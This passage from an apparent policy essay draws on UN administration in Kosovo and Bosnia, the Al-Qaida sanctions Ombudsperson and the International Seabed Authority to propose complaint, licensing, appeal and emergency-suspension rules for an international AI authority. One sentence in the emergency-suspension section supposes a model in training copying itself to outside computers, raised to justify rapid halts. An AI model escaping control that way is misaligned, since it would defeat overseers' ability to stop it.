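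In 2016, the office of UNMIK's Special Representative (SRSG) defended the mission in its *SRSG's statement to the press*. The statement stresses that the recommendations were always advisory and that the mission had to obey the General Assembly's rules. It also presents the Panel's creation as proof of the UN's commitment to human rights. The argument about the rules is sound where money is concerned, but UNMIK does not explain why it could not apologise publicly, which would have cost almost nothing.

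### What the Panel achieved in law

The Panel's members regard their case law as its main achievement. The Panel could review violations only from April 2005 onward, but most of the killings and abductions had happened in 1999 and 2000. The European Court of Human Rights had already held that the duty to investigate a suspicious death or disappearance continues until the authorities fulfil it. The Panel applied this to UNMIK, so it could examine whether UNMIK's police had properly investigated a 1999 killing after April 2005, though not whether UNMIK should have prevented it. It held that the duty also covered killings by private armed groups, and that leaving a family without information for years could amount to inhuman treatment.

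UNMIK argued that it deserved special consideration because it had begun work in the aftermath of a war. The Panel accepted this for the early period, but noted that in January 2003 the Secretary-General had described Kosovo's police and courts as "well-functioning", so by then the circumstances no longer excused a failure to investigate.

Another group of cases, mostly brought by Serbs who had fled in 1999, concerned a letter that UNMIK's justice department sent to every court in Kosovo in August 2004. The department asked the courts to suspend between 17,000 and 18,000 claims for damaged or occupied property until there was a better way to handle them. UNMIK took four years to tell the courts to resume. The Panel agreed that the courts needed protection from so many claims, but held that the open-ended suspension had denied the owners access to a court.

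The Panel also applied social rights, which the European Court seldom considers. It found that the pension of 45 euros a month that UNMIK paid an elderly man whose Yugoslav pension had stopped was not enough for basic goods and services. No court has to follow these opinions, but a lawyer challenging another international body can cite them as examples of how human rights treaties apply to an organisation that governs people.

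### The case for an advisory body

Supporters of advisory bodies can point out that in 2005 UN headquarters would approve only a panel without binding powers. Nobody has ever created the human rights court that the Venice Commission wanted, and if the reformers had held out for it, 527 complainants would probably have had no hearing at all.

Publication can also put pressure on an organisation that cannot be ordered to act. When UNMIK set up the Panel, the Venice Commission welcomed it and emphasised that its opinions, though not binding, would be public. Publishing opinions meets Bovens's test if somebody else is willing to act on them. The Security Council could have pressed UNMIK, but the Panel complains that the mission's quarterly reports left out the Panel's key findings. The Council did learn from the reports, in 2015 and 2016, that nobody was paying compensation.

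An advisory body may also get more cooperation, because the organisation has less to lose by answering. The Human Rights Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2011* describes cooperation with UNMIK after the disputes of 2009 as smooth, and UNMIK's replies as punctual and professional. An advisory body may feel freer to develop the law, too, because its opinions are not binding. In *Balaj*, the Panel went further than the European Court, which has no jurisdiction over the UN.

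The strongest argument for giving the body only advisory powers is that binding powers would not have solved the payment problem. An UNMIK regulation created the Panel and could not override the General Assembly, so the Assembly's 1998 resolution would have been an obstacle to paying binding awards too. Binding powers are therefore of limited use unless the founding document also provides money to pay awards.

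Still, the Kosovo record does not support leaving the choice entirely to the organisation under review. UNMIK refused to take steps it was free to take, and by 2016 the Panel had lost faith in its own process. The OSCE proposed a compromise in 2005, and the Security Council later adopted something very similar for a different group of people.

### A recommendation that stands unless someone objects

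A committee of the Security Council's fifteen members keeps a list of people and organisations that it links to Al-Qaida. Every UN member must freeze the assets of those on the list, and the people may not travel abroad. For years, those listed could not see the evidence against them or argue their case before anyone independent.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee listed in October 2001, went to the European Union's courts to challenge the EU regulation that had frozen his assets in Europe. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a Security Council resolution, and that the EU had given Kadi no chance to answer the case against him. It did not claim a power to review the Council itself. The EU listed him again on the basis of a short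 summary of reasons, and in July 2013 the court ruled in his favour a second time.

The first judgment threatened the whole system, because sanctions are much less effective if European governments cannot lawfully apply them. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in 2010. At first she could only report her findings to the committee. In June 2011 the Council decided that when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council.

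During Prost's five years in office, neither the committee nor the Council overturned a recommendation to remove a name. Dozens of people and organisations have left the list through this procedure, including Kadi in October 2012, before his second victory in court.

| | Ombudsperson in Kosovo | Advisory Panel in Kosovo | Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of work | 2000 | 2007 | 2010 |
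| Who can change its powers | Special Representative | Special Representative | Security Council |
| If the organisation does not respond to a recommendation | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | The name comes off the list |

The sanctions Ombudsperson has weaknesses too. The office covers only this one list and has to negotiate with individual governments for access to classified evidence. The UN has employed Ombudspersons on consultants' contracts, which Prost criticised as unsuited to an independent office. Zannier had treated the Kosovo Panel similarly in 2009, insisting that its members were advisers covered by the UN's rules for consultants and contractors. Persuading a committee of five or fifteen members about a single name is also easier than persuading a large mission about its whole police record.

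A court that the Council did not control made it act, but no outside court had comparable power over UNMIK. An AI authority would be closer to the Council's position, because it would depend on its members to carry out its decisions. If it withdrew a company's certificate, national customs officers or regulators would have to enforce the decision, and the company could challenge them in courts outside the authority's control, as Kadi did. Governments that want the authority's decisions to hold everywhere therefore have a practical reason to give it a fair complaints procedure from the start.

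### Rules for an AI authority

The previous section proposed an independent tribunal with the power to bind the authority. Large developers could afford to use it, but a small software firm whose licence the authority revoked by mistake, or a hospital that lost a model it relied on after a halt order, would need something cheaper and simpler. A complaints office could serve them free of charge, investigate their complaints itself and leave only unresolved disputes to the tribunal. In Kosovo, the Panel replaced the Ombudsperson for complaints about UNMIK, and the Panel's members now advise that a future mission should have both kinds of body.

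The treaty should create the complaints office and delay the authority's power to license, inspect or halt until the office has members, staff and a way to receive complaints. Governments that wanted the authority to start work quickly would then have to set up the office quickly too. The delay could be dangerous if a serious accident made the authority necessary within weeks. In that case temporary members, perhaps retired judges whom governments had named in advance, could start at once. The office should be able to examine everything the authority has done since its first day, and should stay open for some years after the authority closes.

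A six-month limit on filing complaints would be too short for people who do not know that an inspector misused their data or that a faulty test caused their loss. The period should start when the complainant could reasonably have found out.

Members of an AI complaints office should serve a single long term, such as seven years, so that nobody can reward or punish them by granting or refusing renewal. Members of the Kosovo Panel formally had two-year terms at first, then one-year terms, and in 2009 the Special Representative renewed them for three months at a time during the dispute over *Balaj*. An outside institution should select the members. This worked well in Kosovo, where the President of the European Court of Human Rights proposed one name for each vacancy and declined to send a longer list for the Special Representative to choose from. A worldwide authority would need a less European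 selector, perhaps a committee of senior judges from several regions.

The treaty should let the complaints body's remaining members keep working when a seat is vacant, and let an outgoing member stay until a successor takes over. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

The authority's management should not control the budget of the complaints office. Member states could set aside a fixed share of the authority's total budget for the office, so that its resources grow as the authority does. Besides lawyers, the office would need a few engineers who can read test results, since many complaints would depend on whether an evaluation was sound. These engineers are scarce and expensive, so a small office may have to borrow them from universities. It should not borrow them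 from the authority or from the companies the authority regulates.

The office also needs its own website and press office, and money for publicity, because most users of AI models will never have heard of the authority. Consumer groups and trade unions should be able to complain on users' behalf, as family members, trade unions and non-governmental organisations could in Kosovo.

**Access to files.** In Kosovo the Panel needed police files to assess police conduct, but UNMIK had handed the files to EULEX, and some had gone to an archive in New York. Retrieving them delayed many cases. An AI authority should have to keep a complete record of each test, inspection and decision for a fixed period, and hand it over within days when the complaints office asks.

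If a file is too dangerous to publish, cleared staff of the complaints office should read it on secure premises and decide what they can tell the complainant. The authority's head should not be able to refuse them access, as the head of UNMIK could. Companies may fairly worry that more readers make leaks more likely, so only a few people, perhaps two or three, should work on each case, and leaks should be punished severely.

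The sanctions model can make the complaints office's findings binding, with one change. A finding would take effect after 60 days unless the authority took the case to the tribunal within that time. The authority would have to start the proceedings and explain itself, and the complainant could wait. The tribunal's decision would then be final.

Safety orders need an exception, since only the tribunal should be able to suspend one. A halt would stay in place until the tribunal ruled, even if the complaints office found no good reason for it. Findings about money need no exception, and the authority should pay what they award from a fund that the treaty creates. The treaty should also state that the fund covers distress and lost opportunities as well as material damage, so that no internal rule can later block those payments.

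Zannier could change the Panel's procedure in the middle of a case that UNMIK was losing patience with. The treaty should fix who may complain, about what and until when, and leave the rest of the procedure to the complaints office. Any later change should come only after the office has given its opinion in public, require a vote of the member states, and not apply to pending cases.

Such an office could become slow or take on more than it should, and if a treaty protected it completely, nobody could correct it. Member states could order a review every few years by people who work for neither the authority nor the office. The office should also report directly to the assembly of member states, because UNMIK's own reports to the Security Council often included little about the Panel beyond the number of cases it had closed.

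## Granting, refusing and withdrawing licences

If an AI authority decides carefully who may train or release a model, its decisions will hurt fewer people, and fewer will need its complaints office. International officials in Bosnia and Kosovo made similar decisions about who could work as a police officer, run a radio station, publish a newspaper or buy a factory. Some of them decided by letter, without a hearing, while others had to answer to a special court.

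### How the UN vetted Bosnia's police

After the war of 1992 to 1995, Bosnia had about 44,000 police officers. Many were former soldiers without police training, and some were suspects in ethnic violence. The peace agreement brought in the International Police Task Force, unarmed UN officers who monitored and trained the local police until the end of 2002. The UN did not govern Bosnia, but the task force's commissioner decided who could be a police officer there. Anyone without the commissioner's certificate had to leave and could never work for a Bosnian police body again.

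Most of the criteria were easy to check. An officer had to be a Bosnian citizen with valid school certificates and no criminal case pending. Lying on the registration form or occupying a refugee's house was enough for a refusal. The vaguest criterion, a "demonstrated ability to uphold human rights and/or abide by the law", appeared in 126 of the 233 refusals that the UN's human rights office examined, according to *On Mount Olympus*, a 2007 report by the European Stability Initiative, a think tank.

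The Venice Commission's *Opinion on a Possible Solution to the Issue of Decertification of Police* (2005) gives 16,762 officers certified and 598 decertified. ESI counts 793 people whom the UN barred, because it includes 237 who lost a provisional permit before the final round as well as 556 whom the commissioner refused in that round. Other bodies used different figures. The mission also overlooked some officers, including more than 100 in one police force, who kept working without knowing whether they were allowed to.

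At first, rejected officers could not appeal. In May 2002 the mission added an internal review, which officers had to request within 14 days, or eight days in the final round. They had to argue against the refusal without seeing the evidence, and neither they nor a lawyer could attend the review. A panel of mission staff advised the commissioner, who had signed the refusal and also made the final decision on the review.

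Even this review changed many results. The commissioner reconsidered 123 of the 471 refusals that went through it, about one in four, so an officer who missed the deadline lost a real chance of a different result. Husein Ramic, a border guard, never had that chance because nobody gave him the refusal letter. The commissioner wrote in November 2002 that Ramic's diploma was invalid, and the border service sent back two confirmations that it was valid. Ramic learned of the refusal in April 2003, when he lost his job and the UN mission had already left.

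Two police dog handlers did receive their letters. They had searched a Sarajevo restaurant for drugs during a raid in 1999, and several people later complained that police had beaten them. The handlers testified that they had seen no violence. The commissioner concluded that they must have taken part in it or helped to hide it, although no prosecutor had charged them. He rejected their appeal in three sentences. Two days later a court acquitted all 19 officers who had stood trial over the raid.

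At least 150 refusals were meant to last only until a criminal or disciplinary case ended. The UN mission closed before many of those cases ended, and the EU police mission that followed declined to finish the work. Zoran Bijelic was told by letter that he could ask for a new decision after the verdict. A court acquitted him in March 2003, but his employer dismissed him in April because he was on the list.

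### Five years to a partial correction

Bosnian courts soon began to find the dismissals unlawful, because a UN refusal was not a ground for dismissing a police officer under Bosnian law. Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, asked UN headquarters to intervene. In October 2003 Jean-Marie Guéhenno, the head of UN peacekeeping, wrote to Bosnia's presidency asking it to set the judgments aside. Letters obtained by ESI show that Ashdown was soon privately pressing Guéhenno to review the doubtful cases. He pointed out that the same lifelong ban applied to people involved in war crimes and to people who had missed a training session. In June 2004 the president of the Security Council issued a statement that endorsed the whole process and told Bosnia to bring its laws into line.

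The Bosnian government then turned to the Venice Commission. The Commission agreed with the UN that no Bosnian court could overturn the refusals, but found that the UN had denied the officers a public, adversarial, impartial and independent examination of their cases. The UN had argued that a dangerous police force was a threat to peace. The Commission accepted that vetting was urgent and that the mission's approaching closure might explain some of the shortcomings, but held that neither justified them. It recommended that the Security Council appoint three independent experts to re-examine the roughly 150 cases that officers had taken to court. The officers would see their files, apart from classified information, and could add their own evidence.

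The Council did not take up the proposal. On 30 April 2007 its president wrote to the Bosnian government that decertified officers could apply for police jobs again. According to *Update Report No. 1* (2007) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, the officers had to go through ordinary recruitment under Bosnian law and disclose the earlier refusal. The High Representative's office (OHR) later stated in *Manipulation of Former Police Officers Shameful* that it had lobbied for a review for three years and that the UN had rejected one.

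This shortened the punishment but left the old findings, including mistaken ones, on the record. A middle-aged officer could now compete for a vacancy as a new recruit. Most Bosnian police bodies opened their vacancies on these terms, but according to OHR's *Protest in Front of a Wrong Address*, Republika Srpska, one of the country's two halves, had not yet made the legal changes.

The vetting itself was probably worth doing. ESI credits the UN with an important part in making Bosnia's police reasonably effective, and criticises only the procedure. Improving the procedure would not have cost much. The mission spent about $150 million a year at its height and could have paid for hearings for the few hundred people it meant to ban for life, but it would have had to start the final round more than five months before closing.

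### Broadcasters and newspapers in Kosovo

On 17 June 2000 Kouchner signed two regulations on the media in Kosovo and put a Temporary Media Commissioner, who worked within the OSCE branch of the administration, in charge of both. Broadcasters needed a licence. Newspapers did not, but the commissioner could punish them with anything from a warning to closure.

The licensing procedure for broadcasters was good, at least on paper. The Temporary Media Commissioner's *Annual Report 2002* explains that the office published its criteria with each call for applications. It mostly ignored the content of the planned programmes and looked at money, equipment, experience and local ownership. In the first round almost everyone with a complete application received a licence. Once frequencies ran short, rival applicants appeared at a hearing open to the press, and five panel members scored each of them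 on eight questions. The members sealed their score sheets and later opened them in front of the applicants. In February 2002, Radio Start beat Radio Art by 420 points to 360 for one town's frequency, and Radio Art had 30 days to appeal.

The open count did not make the panel independent, because three of its five members worked for the commissioner or for the OSCE's media department. Careful scoring did not guarantee a good choice either. TV Dukagjini won the Pristina frequency by a wide margin, but it failed to go on air in time and lost its licence within three months.

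The newspaper cases began on 27 April 2000, when the Albanian-language daily *Dita* accused Petar Topoljski, a Serb who worked for UNMIK, of wartime crimes and printed his photograph. On 15 May he was found dead. On 3 June Kouchner sent in police and soldiers and closed the paper for eight days. RFE/RL reported at the time that the head of the journalists' association objected because no court had been involved. Kouchner could hardly have blamed a lack of time, since the article had appeared five weeks earlier and the body had been found almost three weeks earlier.

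The regulation of 17 June banned the publication of personal details that could put someone's life in danger. *Dita* published such details again on 4 July. According to the OSCE Mission in Kosovo's *Kosovo Temporary Media Commissioner orders DITA to suspend operations* (2000), the commissioner sent a warning on 6 July, fined the paper 25,000 German marks on 20 July, and closed it on 27 July because it had not paid.

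*Dita* and its publisher, Belul Beqaj, appealed the fine to the Media Appeals Board, which could uphold, change or cancel the commissioner's decisions. OSCE Mission in Kosovo's *Kosovo Media Appeals Board decides on Dita appeal against Temporary Media Commissioner* (2000) reports that on 16 September the Board agreed *Dita* had broken the rule. But the Board also found that the commissioner had not given the paper a fair procedure, and sent the case back for a new decision. One member would have changed the decision instead. The Board said the regulation made the commissioner "judge in his own cause", since he both established the violation and chose the penalty. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 had already criticised the rules because the official who enforced them had also drafted them, according to IFEX (2000).

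The commissioner's office changed its practice so that a separate Media Hearing Board examined each case first. The commissioner had to prove the violation, the newspaper could answer in person, and the board had to give a written decision within 72 hours of the closing statements. The commissioner still chose the penalty. The Appeals Board, which had three judges by 2002, continued to correct him. In November of that year it found that *Bota Sot* had not put a man in serious danger, in the sense of the regulation, by calling him a traitor and a collaborator with the Serbian secret service.

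Appeals took months, which is slow for a daily newspaper. The Appeals Board's rules required at least five days' notice of a hearing but set no deadline for a ruling. The Board ruled on *Dita* 58 days after the fine and on *Bota Sot* about four months after the penalty. The newspaper *Epoka e Re* received a fine in February 2001, and the Board considered it in August (OSCE Mission in Kosovo, *Kosovo Media Appeals Board reviews case of Epoka E Re*, 2001). All penalties stayed in force during the appeals.

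In practice the fines had little force. *Bota Sot* refused to pay even after losing its appeals, and UNMIK told the commissioner that it had no clear legal basis for collecting the money. People accused in the press were still in danger. In the summer of 2002 the daily *24 Orë* accused Tahir Zemaj, a former commander, of dozens of murders. He survived an attack a few weeks later, complained to the commissioner and won. Three months after the hearing, gunmen killed him, his son and his nephew. Nobody established that the articles had led to the killings, but the case shows why the office needed an effective penalty as well as a fair way of imposing it.

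### The Trust Agency and its court

The most valuable decisions in Kosovo concerned companies. In June 2002 UNMIK created the Kosovo Trust Agency to manage public enterprises such as the railways and the airport and to privatise others. Under communist Yugoslavia the state had confiscated and reorganised property several times, so many firms had more than one possible owner. A later regulation allowed the agency to sell a firm before its ownership was settled. Momirov (2011), in *Accountability of International Territorial Administrations*, points out that the agency could therefore sell property that belonged to someone else.

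UNMIK foresaw lawsuits and set up a Special Chamber of Kosovo's Supreme Court in the same month. Only this chamber could hear claims against the agency, and its rulings were binding. The Special Representative appointed its five judges, three of them international, after consulting the president of the Supreme Court.

The chamber's judges used their power in the *Termosistem* ruling of 2004, which departed from an UNMIK regulation on workers' shares. In November 2007 the chamber decided in favour of two people who claimed property from the agency, holding that the European Convention on Human Rights overrode two UNMIK regulations that blocked their claims. Privatisation continued, and this is some of the best evidence in the UN's record that an international administration can keep working when a court sometimes rules against it.

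But the chamber was less independent than its rulings suggest. One of the Special Representative's deputies chaired the agency's board, so the agency and the judges who reviewed it both depended on the Special Representative. There was also no proper appeal until 2008, as UNMIK had dropped an early plan for one to save money. A judge or a party could ask the full chamber to reconsider a ruling by three of its members, which happened in 10 to 20 per cent of cases. In 2008 UNMIK added an appeal panel and raised the number of judges to 20.

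Critics also complained about delays. The chamber rarely published its decisions, so the length of a typical case is hard to establish. A licensing tribunal should therefore have to publish how long each case has been pending, so that governments can see a backlog growing before applicants give up.

### A licensing body with a court built in

Governments drafting an AI treaty can look to the International Seabed Authority, a licensing body whose founding treaty also created a court for its disputes. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put the Authority in charge of the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters, and nobody may explore or mine there without a contract from it. The convention also created the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of 11 of the 21 judges of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg. The tribunal's judges, rather than the Authority, choose the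 chamber's members.

Member states can sue the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and so can a company that holds a contract. A company whose application the Authority has refused can also sue, without its government bringing the case, if it met the conditions and a member state sponsors it. The chamber's judgments are enforceable in every member state in the same way as those of that state's highest court. A similar rule would have made it easier for the commissioner in Kosovo to enforce his fines. Conservation groups and coastal residents have no right to sue, even if they think the Authority has granted a contract it should have refused.

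Article 189 of the convention bars the chamber's judges from replacing the Authority's discretion with their own and from striking down its general rules. They can decide whether the Authority exceeded or misused its powers, whether applying a rule in a particular case breaks the contract or the convention, and whether the Authority owes damages.

An AI treaty that copied Article 189 word for word would give a rejected developer little help, because most cases would be about whether the model is too dangerous, and the authority would call that a matter of discretion. It would be better for the tribunal to let the member states decide how much risk is acceptable, since that is a political choice, and to review only whether the tests show that a particular model exceeds that level. That is a question of fact, and judges with technical help can examine it in full, as the Media Appeals Board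 could.

The convention gives contractors more protection from penalties than the Kosovo rules did. Except in an emergency, the International Seabed Authority may not suspend or end a contract until the contractor has had a reasonable chance to go to court, whereas the commissioner's penalties in Kosovo applied throughout the appeal. An application that the Seabed Authority's expert commission has recommended also counts as approved if the council does not decide on it in time, normally within 60 days. That rule would be reckless for a dangerous training run, because an AI authority might miss the deadline only because its staff were overwhelmed.

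By the end of 2024 the chamber had given one advisory opinion, in 2011, and had not decided any disputes over a refused contract. Governments agreed to its design, but it has barely been tested in use. The chamber also has no power over countries that have not joined the convention. The United States never joined, and in 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold contracts from the Authority, applied to the American government for permission to mine instead. If the United States stayed out of an AI authority, the largest applicants could turn to the American government in the same way.

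### A procedure for AI licences

Earlier sections proposed that an assembly of member states adopt an AI authority's standards, an inspectorate establish the facts, and an independent panel decide. Dividing the work of licensing in the same way would keep inspectors from judging their own findings, unlike in the *Dita* case, where the commissioner did so.

The assembly would publish the criteria, each with the test that measures it and the result needed to pass. For the security of model weights, for example, a company might pass if a hired team tried for a month to steal a copy and failed. Companies could train their models to pass a known test, so the authority should announce what it measures but keep the questions secret until afterwards. The authority will still need some room for judgement, because new dangers will arise that no test covers. But given what happened in Bosnia, a general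 clause such as "insufficient commitment to safety" should never be the only ground for a refusal.

Before the panel decides, the company should receive the inspectors' draft report, with the evidence, and have time to respond. A refusal should state the criterion it rests on, the evidence, and the change that would lead to a different decision. The appeal period should start when the company confirms that it has received the refusal, so that no company loses its right to appeal because a letter was not delivered. A provisional refusal should set a date by which the panel must decide again, and the treaty should name who takes over the file if the authority closes.

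At the hearing, the company's engineers could question the inspectors, and the panel could order both sides to repeat a disputed test together. An appeal to the tribunal would cover both facts and law. If the panel missed its deadline, that would count as a refusal, and the company could appeal at once.

A wrongly granted licence is harder to challenge than a wrongly refused one, because the applicant has no reason to complain. Under the seabed rules, only a state could take such a case to court. An AI treaty should also give its complaints office that right, so that the office could act for the people who would bear the risk.

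Before withdrawing a licence, the authority should give the holder a warning and time to repair the fault. For lesser faults, such as late reports or unpaid fees, withdrawal should wait for the appeal, as under the seabed rule. If the fault makes the model dangerous, withdrawal should take effect at once. Penalties should fit the fault, with several steps between a warning and a ban, and any lifetime ban should be open to later review.

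### An invented case, day by day

In an invented case, a company asks for a licence to train a model far above the threshold. The inspectorate tests a smaller version and reports that it gives dangerous help with biology and that the company protects its weights poorly, so the panel refuses the licence.

| Step | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Authority checks that the application is complete | 5 | 5 |
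| Inspectors run tests and send the company a draft report | 25 | 30 |
| Company answers in writing | 10 | 40 |
| Panel holds a hearing | 5 | 45 |
| Panel refuses, with written reasons | 7 | 52 |
| Company appeals | 14 | 66 |
| Authority replies and hands over its file | 7 | 73 |
| Tribunal holds a hearing | 14 | 87 |
| Tribunal rules | 14 | 101 |
| Panel decides again | 14 | 115 |

In this case the tribunal finds that the inspectors tested an outdated version without the company's latest safeguards, but were right about the security of the weights. It sends the case back. By then the company has repaired its security, and on day 115 the panel grants the licence on condition that inspectors test the model again halfway through training.

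Developers would call that slow. In 2025 Anthropic released three versions of its largest model, Claude Opus, 75 and 111 days apart, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about 97 days after GPT-5. The first decision, on day 52, would fit between two releases, but a full appeal would set a company back by about one generation of models.

How much the 52 days delay a company depends on when it applies. A very large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity, which take many months to arrange, and the company could apply during that time. But a company waiting for a licence to release a finished model loses sales every day. The authority should test such a model during training, so that most of the 52 days have passed before the model is ready.

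The timetable is also optimistic. The appeal takes 49 days from refusal to ruling, which is faster than any of the three newspaper appeals in Kosovo. If the appeal took as long as *Epoka e Re* waited just for the Board to consider its case, the final decision would come after about eight months. To meet the timetable, the tribunal would need permanent judges and engineers with few other duties. The treaty would also have to state what happens when the tribunal is late. A reasonable rule would let the company ask for a provisional licence for a smaller run while it waits.

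### Emergency suspension

Some dangers require action in less than 52 days. If a model in training starts to copy itself to outside computers, the authority must be able to stop the run within hours and hear the company afterwards. Kosovo shows how easily such a power can end up outside the normal procedure. The print regulation of June 2000 provided for warnings, fines and appeals, but its last substantive section let the Special Representative take any action he thought necessary for security, with no right of appeal.

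The seabed rules are better on this point. The secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority can take immediate temporary measures against serious harm to the marine environment. These measures last until the Authority's council, which represents the member states, acts on them or 90 days pass, whichever comes first.

For AI, a judge should review a suspension much sooner. The authority's head could order one on grounds listed in the treaty, such as an imminent risk of mass casualties or the theft of model weights. The company would receive written reasons within 24 hours and a hearing before the tribunal within five days. The tribunal would have to confirm, change or lift the order within 14 days. The order would stay in force until then, because a mistaken release could be irreversible. The 90-day limit on emergency measures without member states' consent would also apply.

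A two-week pause would be tolerable for a training run. Developers save copies of a model regularly during training, so they could resume from the last one, and the loss would be the cost of idle chips. For a model that millions of people already use, two weeks is a long time, almost as long as the 18 days for which two American models went offline in June 2026. For such a model, the tribunal should decide within three days whether a milder order would do, such as switching off one dangerous function or restricting access to known customers.

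The head of the authority might still use the emergency power to avoid an awkward hearing. The treaty should therefore limit the power to dangers that leave no time to hear the company first. Under that limit, Kouchner would have had to hear *Dita*'s editor before closing the paper, because the article had appeared five weeks earlier. A second suspension of the same model for the same reason should also require the tribunal's prior consent.

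### Do appeals let rich firms buy delay?

Delay helps a company only if it can keep operating in the meantime. A company with a large legal department can file hundreds of pages, challenge every test and wear down a small authority. But a developer whose first application has failed may not train while it appeals, so a slow case hurts the developer most. A company that keeps its licence during an appeal does benefit from delay, so withdrawals for safety reasons have to take effect at once. In Kosovo, the penalty against *Bota Sot* stayed in force during its appeal, and the newspaper gained only because nobody could collect the fine.

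Fixed deadlines for both sides, limits on the length of submissions and a single appeal would contain most of the remaining abuse. The tribunal could also charge a fee proportional to the cost of the planned training run, so a large developer would pay for the extra work it caused and a university would pay almost nothing.

The more serious risk is that the authority grants a doubtful licence to avoid another lawsuit. No procedure removes that temptation, but a tribunal that defers to the member states on the acceptable level of risk would reduce it, since the authority would only have to defend its evidence. The complaints office's right to challenge a licence would also put some pressure on the authority to refuse doubtful applications.

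### Evidence the applicant may not see

An authority will sometimes hold evidence that seems too sensitive to disclose, though much of it will be less secret than it first appears. If a test shows that a model helps with building a weapon, cleared engineers from the developer can usually read the result in a secure room, because the company already has the model and could run the same test. Evidence about a rival's technology requires trade-secret protections, which the authority will need for inspections anyway. The hard cases involve intelligence, such as a government's warning that a company's investor works for a foreign secret service.

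An authority that accuses someone without giving evidence may not have any, as a case from Bosnia illustrates. ESI describes two officers whom the UN accused of beating prisoners at a detention camp, in letters that began "You have been identified as" and cited no source. The UN's own human rights office later asked the war crimes tribunal in The Hague and the relevant Bosnian prosecutors about the two men, and none of them had any evidence against either.

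An AI tribunal could borrow Britain's method for handling secret evidence. Since the late 1990s, British courts have used special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. Once they have read it, they may not normally discuss the case with that person. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, that this is fair only if the person knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. The sanctions Ombudsperson has to negotiate with each government for classified files. To avoid this problem, the treaty should oblige members to give the tribunal any evidence they want the authority to rely on.

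The AI tribunal could apply the same minimum. The company would always learn the substance of the accusation, such as "an investor with a share of more than ten per cent acts for a foreign government", but not its source. If a government would not allow that, the authority could use the evidence for a suspension of a few weeks but not for a final refusal. The authority would therefore occasionally have to license a company that it had good secret reasons to distrust. It could still attach strict conditions, such as on-site inspectors or the removal of the investor, and the government with the intelligence could act under its own law. Letting the authority refuse for reasons that nobody outside it can test would be worse, because it could then base any refusal on secret evidence, even if that evidence was wrong.

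## Running inspections: entry, seizure, secrecy and staff conduct

A licensing panel depends on evidence from inspectors. Companies will not always hand it over willingly, so inspectors may have to enter a building, copy records or stop work in progress. In most legal systems, a judge approves such steps beforehand or reviews them soon afterwards. In Kosovo, the Special Representative and the commander of the NATO-led force used a harsher measure, detention, without either check, sometimes after a court had ordered the person's release.

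### Detention by executive order

In May 2000 UN police arrested Afrim Zeqiri, a Kosovo Albanian, for the murder of three Serbs in the village of Cernica. Local prosecutors dropped the case and an international judge ordered his release, but the force's commander kept him in custody. That summer Kouchner prolonged the detention by executive order, which needed only his signature. The following January UNMIK changed the law so that an international prosecutor could revive the case. Prosecutors could use the new provision for only 30 days, and Marshall and Inglis concluded from this, in *The Disempowerment of Human Rights-Based Justice in the United Nations Mission in Kosovo*, that UNMIK had written it for Zeqiri alone. A court acquitted him in 2002 for lack of evidence, after about two years in custody.

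The best-known case began on 16 February 2001, when a remote-controlled bomb killed 11 Serbs on a bus travelling under military escort. Police arrested four Kosovo Albanians. According to Amnesty International's *The legacy of past human rights abuses* (2004), DNA on a cigarette end linked one of them, Florim Ejupi, to the site. In late March a panel of international judges kept Ejupi in custody and ordered the release of the other three, Avdi Behluli, Çelë Gashi and Jusuf Veliu.

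Hans Haekkerup, Kouchner's successor, kept the three in detention through seven consecutive orders, according to IWPR's *Kosovo* (2002). Ejupi, the only suspect the judges wanted held, escaped in May from Camp Bondsteel, the American base where the force kept its detainees. A court later sentenced him to 40 years, but Reuters reported that international judges ordered his release after he appealed.

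UNMIK never published rules for these orders. In an October 2001 review of Kosovo's courts, the OSCE found a test only in a letter that the Special Representative had sent to the Secretary-General in January. The test required a strong case against the suspect, a danger to public security if the suspect was released, and reason to believe that officials would manipulate the proceedings. The bus case does not fit this test well, because three international judges had found the evidence too weak, and UNMIK had brought in international judges because it distrusted the local ones.

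The detainees got a letter quoting parts of the order instead of the order itself, and the letter did not name the alleged crime or explain how to challenge the detention. When UNMIK moved two of the bus suspects to other prisons in July, their lawyers could not visit them at first, because visits required a court's permission and the courts no longer had charge of men they had ordered released. An international judge eventually gave permission.

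### The Detention Review Commission

Haekkerup responded to the criticism on 25 August 2001 with a regulation that created the Detention Review Commission. The Special Representative appointed its three members, who were international judges from outside Kosovo. They could approve a detention if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a crime and the suspect might flee, interfere with evidence or offend again. Their decision would count as a decision of Kosovo's Supreme Court.

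The Commission met on 19 and 20 September to consider the three bus suspects. UNMIK's *Supreme Court Releases Nis Bus Bomb Suspects* (2001) states that the Commission extended their detention by three months, relying partly on information that could not be released in court. IWPR reports that the information was kept secret because disclosure would have put the source at risk.

The Ombudsperson had rejected the arrangement a week before the hearing. He and the OSCE both found that it did not meet human rights standards. UNMIK had promised "independent judicial review", but the Special Representative was a party to every case and had chosen the judges, apparently for only three months. Day calls the Commission largely a public relations manoeuvre. The grounds in the regulation were also the ordinary grounds for holding a suspect before trial. International judges had already ruled against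 UNMIK on those grounds in March, and UNMIK then put the same question to judges it had picked for the purpose.

One clause did help the suspects, because it treated the Commission's decision as the Supreme Court's, so only the Supreme Court could grant a further extension. On 18 December three international judges of that court refused an extension, and the men left custody the next day, nearly nine months after the first order to release them.

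### Detention on a commander's authority

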